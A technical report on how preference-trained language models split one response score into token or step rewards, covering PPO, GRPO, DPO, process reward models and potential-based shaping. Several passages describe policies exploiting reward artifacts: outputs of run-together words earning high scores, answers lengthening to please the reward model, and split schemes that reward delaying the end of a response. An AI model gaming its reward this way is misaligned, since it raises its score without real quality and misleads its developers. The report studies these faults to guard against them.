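# Artifacts when sequence-level preference scores are spread across individual tokens

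## Preference scores, tokens and the credit problem

Credit assignment in language model training is the problem of working out how much each part of a response contributed to a judgment of the whole. Developers often train a model on a single score per response, based on which answers people or other AI systems prefer. But the model writes its response in small pieces called tokens, and training has to change the probability of each one. Many methods therefore turn the score into a separate reward for every token or reasoning step. Those rewards can follow regular patterns that have little to do with the quality of the text, such as higher rewards for longer text or for one of two wordings with the same meaning. It is harder to determine whether a model learns to exploit these patterns during training.

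### From preference pairs to a score

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything written so far. The system draws one, appends it, and repeats until it draws a special end marker. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards for its actions, and its policy is the rule for choosing the next action. Here the policy is the language model, and each token is an action.

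Preference training starts from comparisons between responses. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, contractors ranked four to nine responses to the same prompt, and the developers split each ranking into pairs of one preferred and one rejected response. Each pair shows which response was preferred, but not which words led to the preference. The pairs are also noisy, because the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

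A reward model turns these pairs into scores. It is usually a language model with an extra output layer that produces one number, and developers fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that ties the chance of winning a comparison to the difference between two scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Scores of 2.0 and 1.0 give the first response a 73% chance of being preferred, and so do scores of 12.0 and 11.0. Only the difference between scores affects this probability, so the zero point is a convention. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, shifted their scores so that human-written reference summaries averaged zero.

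The usual design takes the score at the last token, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, because by then the model has processed the entire response. The same output layer would produce a number at any earlier token, but Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) point out in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* that the training loss uses only the final one, and they treat the others as invalid.

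### One score on the last token

In the next stage the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, typically Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), raises or lowers the probability of the tokens. Developers also keep a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, the reference model, and charge the policy for moving away from it. The charge goes by the name of KL penalty, after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ. *SCAR* (2025) gives the standard reward for the token at position *t*:

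$$R_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} + \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } t = T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* the response, *T* its last position, π the policy, π_ref the reference model, and β the strength of the penalty. Every token gets its own small penalty, and the last token also gets the whole score. (A token gets a small bonus instead if the policy makes it less likely than the reference model does, but on average the term is a penalty.) Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output and to keep the text close to the reward model's training data. In one summary that Huang and colleagues plot, the end marker receives 4.50 from the reward model and all the other rewards are KL penalties.

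*From r to Q* (2024) calls this arrangement a contradiction, since the reward model treats the response as one choice while the optimization runs token by token. Three quantities connect the response's score to the update at each token. The return at a token is the sum of the rewards from that token to the end of the response. The baseline is the expected return before the policy picks the token. In PPO, a second trained model, the value function, estimates this baseline. The advantage is the return minus the baseline. Training makes a token more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

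Suppose the prompt asks whether ice sinks or floats, the policy answers "Ice floats." and the reward model scores the answer 2.0. With invented penalties and baselines:

| Token | Reward | Return | Baseline | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice | −0.1 | 1.7 | 1.2 | +0.5 |
| floats | −0.2 | 1.8 | 1.2 | +0.6 |
| . | 0 | 2.0 | 2.1 | −0.1 |
| end marker | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | +0.1 |

The expected return rises from 1.2 to 2.1 when the policy writes "floats". "Ice" doesn't change the expected return, but its advantage is +0.5 because its return includes the good choice that came next. If the policy had written "sinks" instead, "Ice" would probably have received a negative advantage. This noise averages out over many samples. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) show in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that subtracting a baseline reduces the noise without changing the average direction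 of the update. Some noise still remains.

### Why developers want token rewards

The noise is tolerable with four tokens. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment, puts typical responses at about 500 tokens for school-level maths problems and at 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition problems. If one score is spread across thousands of tokens, most of each update adjusts tokens that made no difference, and it takes a great many samples to isolate the ones that did.

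Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common alternative to PPO, makes the difficulty plain. It samples several responses to a prompt, measures each score against the group's average, and gives the result to every token of the response alike. A solution with a sound set-up and a slip in its last step then takes the same penalty on its good steps as on its bad one, as Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*

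*Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning* (2023) adds that when training discounts later rewards, a score given at the end has little effect on the early tokens, which are then guided mainly by upcoming KL penalties. Preference training usually has no discount, but PPO's usual advantage estimate has a similar effect. It is a weighted sum of the value function's prediction errors at the current and later tokens, with smaller weights for errors further ahead. Huang and colleagues use a factor of 0.95 per token and summaries of up to 53 tokens, so an error at the end of the longest summary counts toward the first token's advantage with a weight of about 7%. Credit for early tokens therefore depends on the value function having already learned to predict the score. Huang and colleagues describe a trained value function as acting like a reward model for each token,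 so ordinary PPO already provides a rough division of credit.

Finer credit assignment does not always justify the extra computation. Singh and colleagues trained small models on maths problems with checkable answers and scored the segments of each solution by sampling continuations from every cut point and counting how many ended correctly. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, this method was 1.5 percentage points ahead of plain GRPO after the same number of updates. It was 14.3 points behind at the same number of generated tokens, because the continuations used 91% of them, and 7.8 points behind at equal training time. This result counts against token rewards that require a lot of computation. Methods that require less are appealing largely because they take token rewards from a model the developer already has, and the doubt about them is less about computation than about whether those rewards are meaningful.

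### Ways of spreading a score

The simplest method gives every token equal credit. GRPO does this by copying the whole advantage onto each token rather than dividing it among them.

Another family of methods uses the reward model to calculate each token's share of the score. According to *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026), *RED* (2024) scores the partial response after each token and credits that token with the change in score. The 2026 paper proposes using the reward model's gradients instead.

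Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It implicitly scores a response as β times the logarithm of the ratio between the response's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. Each probability is a product over tokens, so the score is a sum with one term per token. *Se-DPO* (2026) uses these terms as token credit but notes that other splits are also valid, since potential-based shaping can change the terms.

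A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a chain of reasoning. Developers commonly train one on labels that mark every step as correct, neutral or incorrect. With these labels, there is no overall preference score to divide among the steps.

When a training algorithm uses step scores as rewards, the return at any point is the sum of the step scores still to come, as Wang and colleagues write it. Other ways of combining the scores, such as taking the lowest or multiplying them, can rank solutions differently. Suppose one solution has three steps, another has ten, and every step scores 0.9. The sums are 2.7 and 9.0, which favors the longer solution. Taking the lowest score gives a tie, and multiplying favors the shorter solution, 0.73 to 0.35. The step labels do not determine which of these quantities the policy should maximize.

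Token rewards can be checked against the original preference score. If they add up to that score for every response, responses keep their ranking and only the timing of the reward changes. Otherwise the policy trains on a new objective. A method's description does not always make clear which case applies. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) gives each sentence's tokens non-negative weights that sum to one, which preserves the sentence's reward exactly. In practice, however, it uses the weights to scale PPO's advantages and then clips the result, and these two operations are not guaranteed to preserve the exact sum.

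### Artifacts, exploitation and faults in the score

An artifact is a regular pattern in token or step rewards that comes from the method rather than the quality of the text. To identify one, a researcher needs an independent estimate of how much credit the token should receive. The most direct way to estimate this is to replace the token with an alternative, let the policy continue from the same point, and compare the outcomes. Zhang argues that value functions, PRMs and probability ratios remain proxies for causal credit until someone calibrates them against such a test. Few studies do this, and many rely on a cruder sign, such as reward assigned to tokens that plainly add nothing.

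A policy exploits an artifact when it uses the artifact to raise its reward while an independent measure of quality stays flat or falls. Scores on fixed text cannot establish this, however lopsided they are, because training may never push the policy towards the pattern. Showing exploitation requires a training run in which the policy produces more of whatever the artifact rewards, and its reward rises as a result. A quality measure that played no part in the training, such as human ratings or the share of correct answers, must also fail to rise with the reward. Because policies drift in many ways during training, a comparison run is also needed, with the same response scores but without the suspect method of dividing them among tokens.

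Two runs by Huang and colleagues show why the comparison matters. In both, a policy with one billion parameters earned a higher reward than in the other runs of that size and moved far from the reference model. Yet a GPT judge preferred its summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time, and some of the output consisted of words run together without spaces. The policy exploited the response score itself, which was placed on the end marker as usual and not divided among tokens. The reward models of that size were unreliable to begin with, agreeing with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of pairs.

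The two kinds of fault are easiest to confuse when the bias is towards length. If raters like long answers, or the reward model overstates how much they do, the response score favours length before anyone divides it among tokens. Stiennon and colleagues had people edit summaries to improve them. When the edits also made the summary shorter, human evaluators preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, studied the bias during training with standard PPO. On WebGPT, a set of human comparisons between long answers to questions, average length rose from 100 to 230 tokens, and only 2% of the gain in reward remained when they compared answers of similar length. On technical questions from Stack Exchange, where answers were already near the length limit, 53% remained.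 They then replaced the reward model with a formula based only on length. The resulting policy beat the starting model in 56% of simulated comparisons, against 58% for the policy trained on the real reward model, though the simulated judges may also favour longer answers.

All of this happened with one undivided score per response. So if responses get longer when a method spreads the score over tokens, that alone is weak evidence that the spreading is the cause. A fair test compares a run that uses one score per response with a run that divides the score among tokens, keeping the reward model and everything else the same. Lengthening in both runs suggests that the score is responsible, and any extra lengthening in the run with token rewards suggests that the way the method divided the score is also a cause.

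## Theory: what a response score does not settle about its tokens

Suppose a reward model gives a three-token response a score of 6. The tokens could receive rewards of (0, 0, 6), (2, 2, 2) or (5, −1, 2), since each set adds up to 6. The score alone therefore doesn't determine whether the second token's reward is zero, positive or negative.

Preference data cannot distinguish between the three sets of token rewards. When token rewards enter the Bradley-Terry model, as they do in *From r to Q*, the chance of winning a comparison depends only on the sum of each response's rewards. Our response therefore has the same chance of beating any given rival under all three sets. More or cleaner pairs would not help, because every pair compares two sums. Even the total is fixed only up to a constant, which can differ from prompt to prompt without changing the best policy, as *Direct Preference Optimization*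 (2023) points out.

*A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves a matching result for reward models used to score unfinished responses. A reward model can minimize the Bradley-Terry loss on full responses and still give a partial response any score. For example, a three-token response might have a final score of 6, with each token's reward defined as the change in score it causes, starting from 0. If the scores after each token are 0, 0 and 6, the token rewards are (0, 0, 6). Scores of 2, 4 and 6 give (2, 2, 2), and scores of 5, 4 and 6 give (5, −1, 2). The theorem covers everything the loss permits, which is more than a real network will do. A real reward model uses the same weights at every position and may apply sensible judgments to unfinished text, but the loss does not require this.

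An extra assumption can determine the partial scores. Rashid and colleagues also train on partial responses, and assume that the opening of a preferred response is itself preferred to the opening of the rejected one. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the gap between two partial scores then gives the probability that the response with one opening beats the response with the other. This probability is well defined, but it depends on how the responses in the dataset continued, so a promising opening would get a low score if weak writers usually continued it badly.

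### Potential-based shaping

The three sets of rewards differ in a systematic way. Let *s*₀ be the prompt and *s*ₜ the prompt plus the first *t* tokens. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, a potential, to each of these texts, and add the change in potential to each token's reward. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that this leaves the best policy unchanged. Their general form of the added reward is γΦ(*s*ₜ) − Φ(*s*ₜ₋₁), where γ is the discount on later rewards. With no discount, γ is 1 and the total becomes:

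$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[r_t+\Phi(s_t)-\Phi(s_{t-1})\right]=\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t+\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The sum telescopes because every potential between the two ends is added once and subtracted once. If the potential of every finished response is zero, the total changes only by the potential of the prompt, which is the same for every response to that prompt and so doesn't affect how they compare. Starting from (0, 0, 6), potentials of 2 and 4 after the first and second tokens give (2, 2, 2), and potentials of 5 and 4 give (5, −1, 2).

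Without the condition on finished responses, shaping can change which policy is best. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which an episode can end with a reward of 0 or 100. If the 0-reward ending has a potential of 1,000 and the 100-reward ending has a potential of 10, then without discounting the shaped rewards are 1,000 and 110, and the best policy switches to the 0-reward ending. Grześ prevents this by setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops.

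For text, the converse also holds. Take two sets of token rewards that give every response the same total, and define Φ(*s*ₜ) as the accumulated difference between them up to that point. Each text can be reached in only one way, so Φ is well defined, and it is zero at the end of every response because the totals match. The two sets therefore differ only by shaping, so response scores leave exactly one number free for every unfinished text, the value of Φ there. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves a general version for decision problems in which many routes can lead to the same state.

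Shaping does not change exact advantages either. After *t* tokens, the rewards still to come lose Φ(*s*ₜ) in total, whatever the policy writes next. The baseline is an average over those same continuations, so it loses Φ(*s*ₜ) too, and the difference stays the same. Suppose the policy expects a final score of 3 before the first token of our response, 4 before the second and 5 before the third:

| Token rewards | Returns | Exact baselines | Advantages |
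|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 6 | 6, 6, 6 | 3, 4, 5 | 3, 2, 1 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 6, 4, 2 | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| 5, −1, 2 | 6, 1, 2 | 3, −1, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |

*High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015), the source of PPO's usual advantage estimate, states this result for any policy, not only the best one. It follows that, with exact baselines, a faithful split of the score neither helps nor hurts training. Any benefit comes from making the advantages easier to estimate.

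Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, studies shaping in Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps an estimate of future reward for every action in every state. The paper shows that a learner given potential-based shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that receives none but starts with each estimate higher by the state's potential. Wiewiora warns that a badly chosen potential, which amounts to a bad starting point, can make learning much slower.

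### The bicycle that went in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. At first, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting the reward whenever it headed towards the goal. Klassen (2016) quotes their account in lecture slides on the 1999 theorem.

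The slides use a short line of positions as an example. Every move has a reward of −1, reaching the goal adds 100, and each move towards the goal adds a bonus of 3. A step forward therefore nets +2 and a step back −1, so each round trip gains 1, and an agent with unlimited time does better by going back and forth forever than by finishing. If the bonus instead comes from a potential that rises by 3 at each position towards the goal, a step back loses an extra 3. The round trip then totals −2, the same as with no bonus.

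A language model cannot return to an earlier state, because every token makes the text longer, but it can keep earning a bonus by repeating whatever triggers it, such as restating a point or checking the same sum again. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which studies reward functions written by language models, notes that in tasks that end, bonuses at every step can favour longer runs and delay the ending. A bonus given only once for a milestone cannot accumulate, but it can still change which run scores highest.

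Even when token rewards telescope, a positive reward on filler is an incentive to write filler only if nothing later in the response cancels it. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that single steps around a loop can receive positive shaping rewards even though no policy gains from looping. Similarly, a faithful split can give a repeated sentence positive token rewards that later tokens cancel.

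### Keeping the objective or replacing it

Strict redistribution leaves the objective unchanged. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) gives a clean example, using conversation turns instead of tokens. The potential is zero before the first turn and after the last. Each turn before the last is credited with the rise in potential it causes, and the last turn receives the conversation's score minus the credit given to earlier turns. A bad potential can assign credit to the wrong turns, but it doesn't change how the conversations rank. The changes in partial-response score that RED uses have the same form.

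Summing separately learned scores is a different operation, and it can favour longer responses, as the sums of step scores did above. This changes the total scores, so no potential can turn the original scores into these sums. Adding the original score to the sum does not restore the old objective, because the policy then maximizes the two combined.

The new objective may well be better than the old one. A model that recognizes faulty reasoning provides information that a single preference score lacks, and a developer may want the policy to follow it. But the invariance theorem no longer applies, and any evidence that the original score tracks quality doesn't carry over to the new sum, so someone has to check that sum separately. Most problems with process reward models begin with this change of objective. The training experiments later in this report include two attempts to limit them, one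 that rewards differences between adjacent step scores (the Delta mechanism) and one that uses the lowest remaining score in place of the sum.

### Where DPO's token reward comes from

*From r to Q* shows that DPO's token terms redistribute the response score, at least when training reaches its optimum. DPO looks like a third case because it isn't designed to divide a score. The derivation uses two quantities. *V*\*(*s*) is the most that a policy can expect from text *s* onwards, counting both rewards and the KL penalty. *Q*\*(*s*, *a*) is the value of writing token *a* next and then continuing optimally.

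Because the penalty makes it costly to abandon the reference model's habits, the best policy does not always pick the token with the highest value. It gives each token a probability that grows exponentially with its value:

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=e^{(Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s))/\beta},\qquad V^*(s)=\beta\log\sum_a e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms gives β log π\*(*a* | *s*) = *Q*\*(*s*, *a*) − *V*\*(*s*). The value of a token is also its immediate reward, plus the part of the penalty that involves the reference model, plus the value of the text it leads to:

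$$Q^*(s_{t-1},y_t)=r_t+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_{t-1})+V^*(s_t)$$

After the end marker nothing remains to earn, so *V*\* is zero there. Substituting this expression for *Q*\* and moving the reference term to the left gives DPO's token reward:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t\mid s_{t-1})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_{t-1})}=r_t+V^*(s_t)-V^*(s_{t-1})$$

Each token's log-ratio equals its reward plus the change in optimal value, which is potential-based shaping with *V*\* as the potential. When the log-ratios are summed over a whole response, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the response's score minus *V*\* of the prompt. Both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt, so this last term cancels when they are compared. DPO can therefore fit the log-ratios to preference pairs without computing *V*\*.

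In an invented example, the prompt asks who discovered radium and the answer has two tokens. The reference model picks "Marie" or "Isaac" with equal probability, then "Curie" or "Newton" with equal probability. "Marie Curie" scores 2, every other answer scores 0, and β is 1. After "Marie", *V*\* is the logarithm of the average of *e*² and *e*⁰, which is 1.43. After "Isaac" it is 0, and at the prompt it is 0.95.

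| Answer | Score | Reward for first token | Reward for second token | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie | 2 | +0.48 | +0.57 | +1.05 |
| Marie Newton | 0 | +0.48 | −1.43 | −0.95 |
| Isaac Newton | 0 | −0.95 | 0 | −0.95 |
| Isaac Curie | 0 | −0.95 | 0 | −0.95 |

The token credits in each response sum to its score minus 0.95. The credit is also sensible, since "Newton" receives −1.43 after "Marie", where it makes a promising answer wrong, and 0 after "Isaac", where the answer is already wrong.

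*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the use of optimal advantages like these as the reward in a new round of reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the best policies stay the same if the best action in every state has an advantage of exactly zero. An advantage function learned from data may not meet this condition exactly. The paper describes the optimal advantage as a highly shaped reward, because each action's reward already includes its long-run consequences.

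### An optimal Q-function for some reward

*From r to Q* concludes more broadly from the same equations that any language model is the optimal Q-function for some token reward. A language model computes a number, called a logit, for every possible next token and turns the logits into probabilities with the same exponential formula as above. Treating the logits as *Q*\* and solving the equations backwards for *r* gives a reward for which this model is already the best policy.

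The same construction works for a model with random weights. That model would be optimal for a reward that favors gibberish, and its log-ratios would be exact advantages for that reward. So the statement guarantees that the token terms always add up to the implicit reward of the whole response, but not that this reward resembles what people prefer. *From r to Q* acknowledges that the recovered reward may not be smooth or well behaved, and that how close the learned advantages come to the true ones depends on the training data.

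There is no single correct split. Even a perfect DPO model only selects one member of the shaping family, and which one it selects depends on β and the reference model. Suppose that in the radium example the reference model already follows "Marie" with "Curie" 90% of the time, and all the scores stay the same. The reward for "Marie" rises from 0.48 to 0.56, and the reward for "Curie" falls from 0.57 to 0.09. The surname loses most of its credit because the reference model would probably have written it anyway. These rewards are a reasonable measure of what training should change, but they would be misleading as a measure of which word made the answer good.

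### Step values from response labels

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards Without Process Labels*, extended this reading beyond DPO. They train a model on labels for whole responses and score each response as DPO does, with *r*_θ(*y*) = β log(π_θ(*y*)/π_ref(*y*)). The loss can be DPO's or an ordinary classification loss on correct and incorrect answers. They then add up the same log-ratios over only the first *t* tokens and call the sum *q*ₜ. Their main result is an identity:

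$$q_t=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid y_{\le t})}\left[e^{r_\theta(y)/\beta}\right]$$

In words, the partial sum is a kind of average of the model's final scores over all the ways in which the reference model might finish the response. The proof takes one line. Inside the average, *e* to the power *r*_θ/β is just the ratio π_θ(*y*)/π_ref(*y*), and each probability splits into a part for the text so far and a part for the rest:

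$$\sum_{\text{rest}}\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{rest}\mid y_{\le t})\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\le t})\,\pi_\theta(\text{rest}\mid y_{\le t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le t})\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{rest}\mid y_{\le t})}=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\le t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le t})}$$

The reference probabilities of the rest of the response cancel, and the trained model's probabilities of all possible endings add up to 1. The reward for a step is the change in *q* across it, which is the sum of the step's token log-ratios. This gives an implicit process reward model (PRM), which scores steps without needing step labels.

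The proof doesn't use the labels, so the identity, like the statement about Q-functions, holds for any pair of models in which the reference model can produce whatever the trained model can. It relates the step values to the trained model's own scores for finished responses, but doesn't establish whether those scores are good.

Yuan and colleagues call *q*ₜ an exact expectation of the outcome reward, but the exponential also tilts this average towards the best endings. They prove that it lies between the plain mean and the maximum, approaching the mean when β is large and the maximum when β is small. They regard this as an advantage, since the mean of a few sampled endings tends to underrate a step and the maximum to overrate it. But they set β to 0.05, which can make the tilt severe. If the score is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, up to a constant, then a partial solution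 that the reference model completes correctly 1% of the time gets a value of 0.77, and one that it completes correctly half the time gets 0.97. A step that raises the chance of success from 0% to 1% would get almost four times as much credit as a step that raises it from 1% to 50%.

In the team's experiments, a generator model wrote 64 solutions to each maths problem and a reward model chose one. The implicit PRMs chose correct solutions more often than the team's reimplementation of Math-Shepherd, a PRM trained on step labels from sampled continuations. Math-Shepherd also needed about 38 times as much computation to develop. But choosing among finished solutions mostly tests whether the scores rank whole responses correctly, and a reward model can do that even if it distributes credit badly within each response. The team also found that they could drop the reference model with little or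 no loss of accuracy when they built the implicit PRM from a model that had already gone through preference training. The identity fails without the reference model, so something else must explain at least part of the method's success.

### Where the guarantees stop

All of these results assume exact quantities and complete responses. Ordinary training code breaks these assumptions in several places, and some of these differences create new incentives.

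DPO's equation for token rewards relates a reward to its optimal policy. A model trained on a finite set of preference pairs is optimal only for the reward its weights imply, which may differ from the reward behind the preferences. The implied reward also changes during training. *Se-DPO* reports that the 20% of tokens with the largest implicit rewards at earlier checkpoints only partly overlap with the top 20% at the final checkpoint.

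Learned baselines are a further source of error. If the value function's estimates are close to zero, as *S2T-RLHF* observes, nearly every token's advantage takes the sign of the final score, and one update pushes the whole response up or down. Token rewards add a complication, because the value function has to learn the potential as well. Until it has done so, shaping rewards no longer cancel in PPO's usual advantage estimate, which shrinks later prediction errors by a factor λ per token (again 0.95 here). Some algebra shows what they leave behind, apart from a term that the next token cannot affect:

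$$(1-\lambda)\left[\Phi(s_{t+1})+\lambda\,\Phi(s_{t+2})+\lambda^2\,\Phi(s_{t+3})+\dots\right]$$

If the potential stays at 4 for another 10 tokens before the response ends, the estimated advantage rises by 1.6, and if it stays there for 50 tokens, by 3.7. A perfectly faithful split can therefore reward the policy for delaying the end of the response until the value function adjusts.

Discounting has the same effect when the shaping reward omits the discount factor. The leftover term is the same, with γ in place of λ, but here it is part of the objective, so a better value function does not remove it.

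Clipping token rewards can change their sum, so equivalent ways of dividing a response score can give different totals. For example, a score of 6 can be divided among three tokens as (2, 2, 2), (5, −1, 2) or (0, 0, 6). If the developer limits every token reward to the range from −3 to 3, the totals become 6, 4 and 3, respectively.

Normalization can also distort the preference. Subtracting a response's own average from its token rewards makes every total zero, which erases the preference. Subtracting the batch average makes the totals depend on length. With a batch average of 0.5 per token, a three-token response with a total of 6 drops to 4.5, while a ten-token response with the same total drops to 1. A negative batch average favors longer responses instead.

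*RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for dividing a reasoning model's reward among segments of its reasoning, correctly states that for rewards the weights must add up to 1. Its main run divides the weights by the sum of their absolute values, so they add up to less than 1 if any of them is negative. For example, raw weights of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.3 stay the same and add up to 0.6. A smaller run uses a formula that makes every weight positive and the total 1, but a segment that made the correct answer less likely still gets part of the reward for a correct solution.

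They also argue that Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that divides by a fixed maximum length, violates the condition and so changes the best policy. That seems mistaken. Their training formula multiplies each token's update by a weight, and the exact gradient of the expected score gives every token the full advantage, however long the response is. Dividing all updates by one constant only changes the size of the training step. Dividing by each response's own length departs from the exact gradient, even though those weights add up to 1.

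Truncated responses keep credit for endings they don't contain. If our three-token response, with rewards of (5, −1, 2), hits a length limit after two tokens, it keeps a total of 4 for the missing ending. DPO's log-ratios have the same surplus when a response is cut short, equal to the optimal value of the unfinished text. Grześ's remedy for this is to treat the cut-off point as an end and set its potential to zero, even if the same text has a different potential in a response that continues. Truncation also distorts estimates of value from sampled continuations. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that capping the length of the samples discards many of them, including some that would have reached the right answer.

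### From theorems to trained models

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) also proved that the potential-based form is necessary, in the sense that any other added reward can lead to a worse policy in some decision problem. Such a reward may still be harmless in the problem at hand. A per-token bonus may be too small to matter, or the text that would exploit it may be so improbable under the policy that it never comes up in training. The theorem cannot be used to predict whether, or how soon, a particular model will exploit the bonus.

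Two equivalent splits have the same best policy, but they can still produce different models because no training run reaches that policy. Ielanskyi and colleagues use this point to support their own method, arguing that since full convergence is out of reach, faster learning yields a better model. By the same reasoning, a split that puts large, noisy rewards on irrelevant tokens can leave a policy worse off when the training budget runs out, even though it preserves every response's total exactly.

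## Inspection: token scores read out of a trained reward model

While computing the single score used in training, a reward model produces internal values at every token of the response. Several methods turn these values into token rewards without any further training, so researchers can apply them to any text and see which tokens receive high rewards. The methods below start from attention weights, scores of partial responses or gradients, and their results can differ even on whether a token helped.

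### Sharing the score by attention

Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use the reward model's attention weights. In each layer of a typical language model, a token's new representation is a weighted average of information from the tokens up to that point. These weights are positive and add up to 1. The method, Attention Based Credit, takes the last layer's weights at the position where the model computes the score, averages them over the layer's parallel attention heads, and rescales them to add up to 1 over the response. If α_t is the weight on token *t*, the token's reward is:

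$$r_t=\alpha_t\,r(x,y)$$

The developer can mix these token rewards with the ordinary reward on the last token, and the total still equals the response score. Every token reward has the same sign as the score, so in a response that scores 2, a false statement with a large attention weight receives a large positive reward. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that a response with both good and bad parts will have a score closer to zero, which limits the size of the misplaced reward.

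They also argue that the split is potential-based shaping and so leaves the best policy unchanged. But the shaping theorem requires a potential that depends only on the text so far. Theirs is the final score times the attention accumulated so far, and both factors depend on text that the policy has not written yet. This matters because training evaluates each token by its return, which excludes the rewards on earlier tokens, even though a later token can reduce those rewards by taking some of their share of the attention.

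Suppose attention is even and the response scores 2 whether it stops at 10 tokens or continues to 20. If the tenth token is the end marker, its return is a tenth of the score, or 0.2. If the policy writes another word there and continues, the return from that point on is 11/20 of the score, or 1.1. Training therefore favours continuing, although the score is the same. The extra 0.9 comes from the first nine tokens, whose rewards fall from 0.2 to 0.1 each. With a score of −2 the signs reverse, and training favours stopping. The zero point of a reward model is a convention, so the same preferences could lead to longer or shorter responses depending on where the developer sets it. Splitting the score evenly, which Chan and colleagues use as a comparison, has the same problem.

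### Crediting each change in the partial score

RED applies the reward model's output layer after every token and rewards each token with the change:

$$r_t=R(x,y_{\le t})-R(x,y_{<t})$$

RED's token rewards sum to the response's score minus the model's output for the prompt alone, and that output is the same for every response to the prompt. Each reward depends only on the text up to its token, so RED is potential-based shaping in the strict sense and avoids the problem with returns. Unlike attention shares, RED's rewards can be negative in a good response and don't depend on the model's zero point, because a constant added to every output cancels when one output is subtracted from another.

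Huang and colleagues report a reward model's outputs for a summary that begins "Been with GF for" and ends "leave me alone?". The final score is 0.65. The table applies both methods to some of the summary's tokens, using invented attention weights.

| Token | Output after token | RED | Attention weight | Attention Based Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| with | −5.85 | −1.38 | 5% | +0.03 |
| GF | −4.99 | +0.86 | 15% | +0.10 |
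| for | −7.04 | −2.05 | 2% | +0.01 |
| me | −3.93 | +0.70 | 5% | +0.03 |
| alone | −1.83 | +2.10 | 15% | +0.10 |
| ? | 0.24 | +2.07 | 5% | +0.03 |
| end marker | 0.65 | +0.41 | 20% | +0.13 |

Other attention weights would change the sizes of the scores in the last column but not their signs, and no token could get more than 0.65. RED penalizes "with" and "for", which attention can only reward, and gives "alone" more than three times the score of the whole summary. The score of −2.05 for the word "for" is hard to explain.

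### Gradients and token replacement

A third approach estimates how the score would change without a given token. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, define a token's influence as the drop in score when a null token, one with no content, takes its place. Running the reward model once per token would be slow, so they use a gradient, which measures how the score responds to small changes in the input. Models represent each token as a list of numbers, its embedding. With *e*ᵢ as the token's embedding and *e*_∅ as the null token's, the estimate is:

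$$I_i=R(E)-R(E_{i\leftarrow\varnothing})\approx\nabla_{e_i}R(E)^{\top}(e_i-e_\varnothing)$$

One backward pass through the model gives this estimate for every token. The method, P2T, divides the step scores of a process reward model, not preference scores. A token in a step with score *R*ₛ gets:

$$r_i=R_s+\eta\,w_i\,R_s,\qquad w_i=\frac{|I_i|}{\sum_{j}|I_j|}$$

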